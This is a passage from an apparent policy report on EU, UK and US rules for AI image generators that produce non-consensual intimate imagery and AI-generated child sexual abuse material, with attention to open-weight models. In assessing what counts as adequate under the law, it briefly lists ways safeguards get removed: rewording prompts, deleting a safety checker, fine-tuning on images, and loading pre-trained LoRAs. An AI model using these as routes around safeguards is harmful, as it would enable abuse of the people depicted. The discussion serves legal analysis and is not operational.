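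The benefit of withholding a model also ends when another developer publishes an equivalent, which may take only weeks. A short delay can be worthwhile if platforms use the time to prepare filters and investigators learn to recognise the new material, but this temporary benefit is a poor reason to keep a model closed for years.

Withholding the weights also protects people only if the operator prevents misuse of its own service, which xAI at first failed to do with Grok. A middle option is to license the weights only to businesses, as Black Forest Labs does with FLUX 3.1 Image. This gives the company more control over misuse than a public download would, even if it chose this option for commercial reasons.

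### European Union: reasonable and adequate safeguards

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act of 2024, is the strictest of the new laws. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. The new prohibitions began to apply on 2 December and cover AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic intimate pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, and systems that generate CSAM.

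A provider, meaning whoever puts a system on the market or into service, breaks the law if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the law if it offers a general system for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result, without "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent it. The regulation's introductory recitals, which courts use to interpret the binding articles, mention data cleaning, refusal training, prompt filters, output controls and ways to report abuse.

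Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The requirement to demonstrate this should favour developers who test their safeguards and publish the results. A provider must also account for foreseeable attempts to get around its safeguards "without significant technical modification". Rewording a prompt plainly involves no such modification. Deleting a safety checker takes only a small code change, so an open release that relied on a checker alone would have a weak claim to adequacy. Fine-tuning on 1,000 pictures looks more like a significant modification, which suggests that safety tuning could meet the standard even though a determined adversary can remove it. Loading a LoRA that someone else has already trained falls between these two cases.

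The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source systems from many duties but not from its prohibitions. If people get around a safeguard, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system, and the EU gives open-source release as an example of such a distribution method. The EU seems to accept that a developer can't recall downloaded copies, but still to expect it to do something, such as publish a better-protected version.

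It is less clear whether a file of weights counts as a system. The AI Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as an interface, so a Space or a phone app would qualify. A developer who uploads only the weights might argue that the prohibition doesn't apply, although the reference to open-source releases shows that lawmakers had open developers in mind. The European Commission is taking comments on its draft guidelines on the prohibitions until 8 January 2027.

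The rules don't cover sexual imagery that shows invented people, cartoons, or partial nudity without intimate parts, or that is made with the person's consent. Medical tools and clothing try-on tools are still allowed if they meet the consent conditions. A business that uses a general system for lawful work doesn't break the prohibition if the system accidentally produces a forbidden picture. Developers may test for AI CSAM only where national law gives them a defence for doing so.

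The AI Act's duties for users exclude purely personal activity, so dealing with private abusers falls mostly to other laws. Criminal law, for example, would have to cover someone who uses an image generator at home to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* (2026) reports that the Commission questioned Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on the first day about access to nudifier apps. Neither Hugging Face nor Civitai was on that list. A day later, nine of the ten most popular nudifier websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is too short to judge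 the law, but a fine based on turnover is less of a threat to anonymous operators outside Europe than to Apple.

### United Kingdom: offences aimed at purpose-built tools

British law focuses on people who make or supply abusive tools. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (15 October 2026) is guidance for police on new offences covering nudification tools. Harlan and colleagues note that a 2025 law also makes it a crime to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent.

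The Crime and Policing Bill, which the UK government introduced in February 2025, included a separate offence for generators of AI CSAM. As introduced, the offence covered making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to create such images, including computer files, with a maximum sentence of five years. This wording closely fits a LoRA trained on abuse images, so merely possessing one would be a crime. It doesn't fit a general base model that somebody could misuse, so the offence would not by itself stop a developer from publishing such a model's weights.

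In November 2025 the government proposed an addition that would let it authorise AI developers and child-protection bodies, including the IWF, to test whether models can produce CSAM. This would most help developers of open-weight models, because they need to know this before they publish the weights.

The legal status of these two provisions is less certain than the European ban's. Shultz and colleagues describe Britain's 48-hour deadline for removing intimate images as enacted by October 2026. That deadline came from the same bill as the two provisions, which suggests that Parliament has passed the bill. But British laws often come into force in parts, and guidance on nudification tools doesn't show that the generator offence or the testing power has taken effect.

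### United States: publication and removal

Federal law in the United States deals mainly with images after publication. The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including AI-made ones, under certain conditions. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' content have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Harlan and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't criminalise making the images, and that the duties of companies that build the tools are unclear. Separate federal laws prohibit AI CSAM and make no exception for testing.

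The Act has little direct effect on open weights. A LoRA is not an intimate image, so the duty to remove images might apply to sample pictures on a model's page but leave the LoRA file available. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which runs a helpline for victims, supports faster removal but worries that the Act has no protection against false complaints.

Congress has considered using the government's buying power to encourage safeguards. A Senate bill that passed committee in May 2026 would require intelligence agencies to check AI models for safeguards against NCII and AI CSAM before using them. If the bill became law, developers who wanted government customers would have a reason to document their safeguards, but other developers could ignore it.

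Some states go further than federal law. Kamachee and colleagues report that Arkansas, for instance, lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make deepfakes if the developer lacked "reasonable safeguards". The phrase resembles the European test and raises the same difficulty for open weights. A court would have to decide whether a safeguard is reasonable if it protects nearly all ordinary users but a skilled person can remove it in an afternoon.
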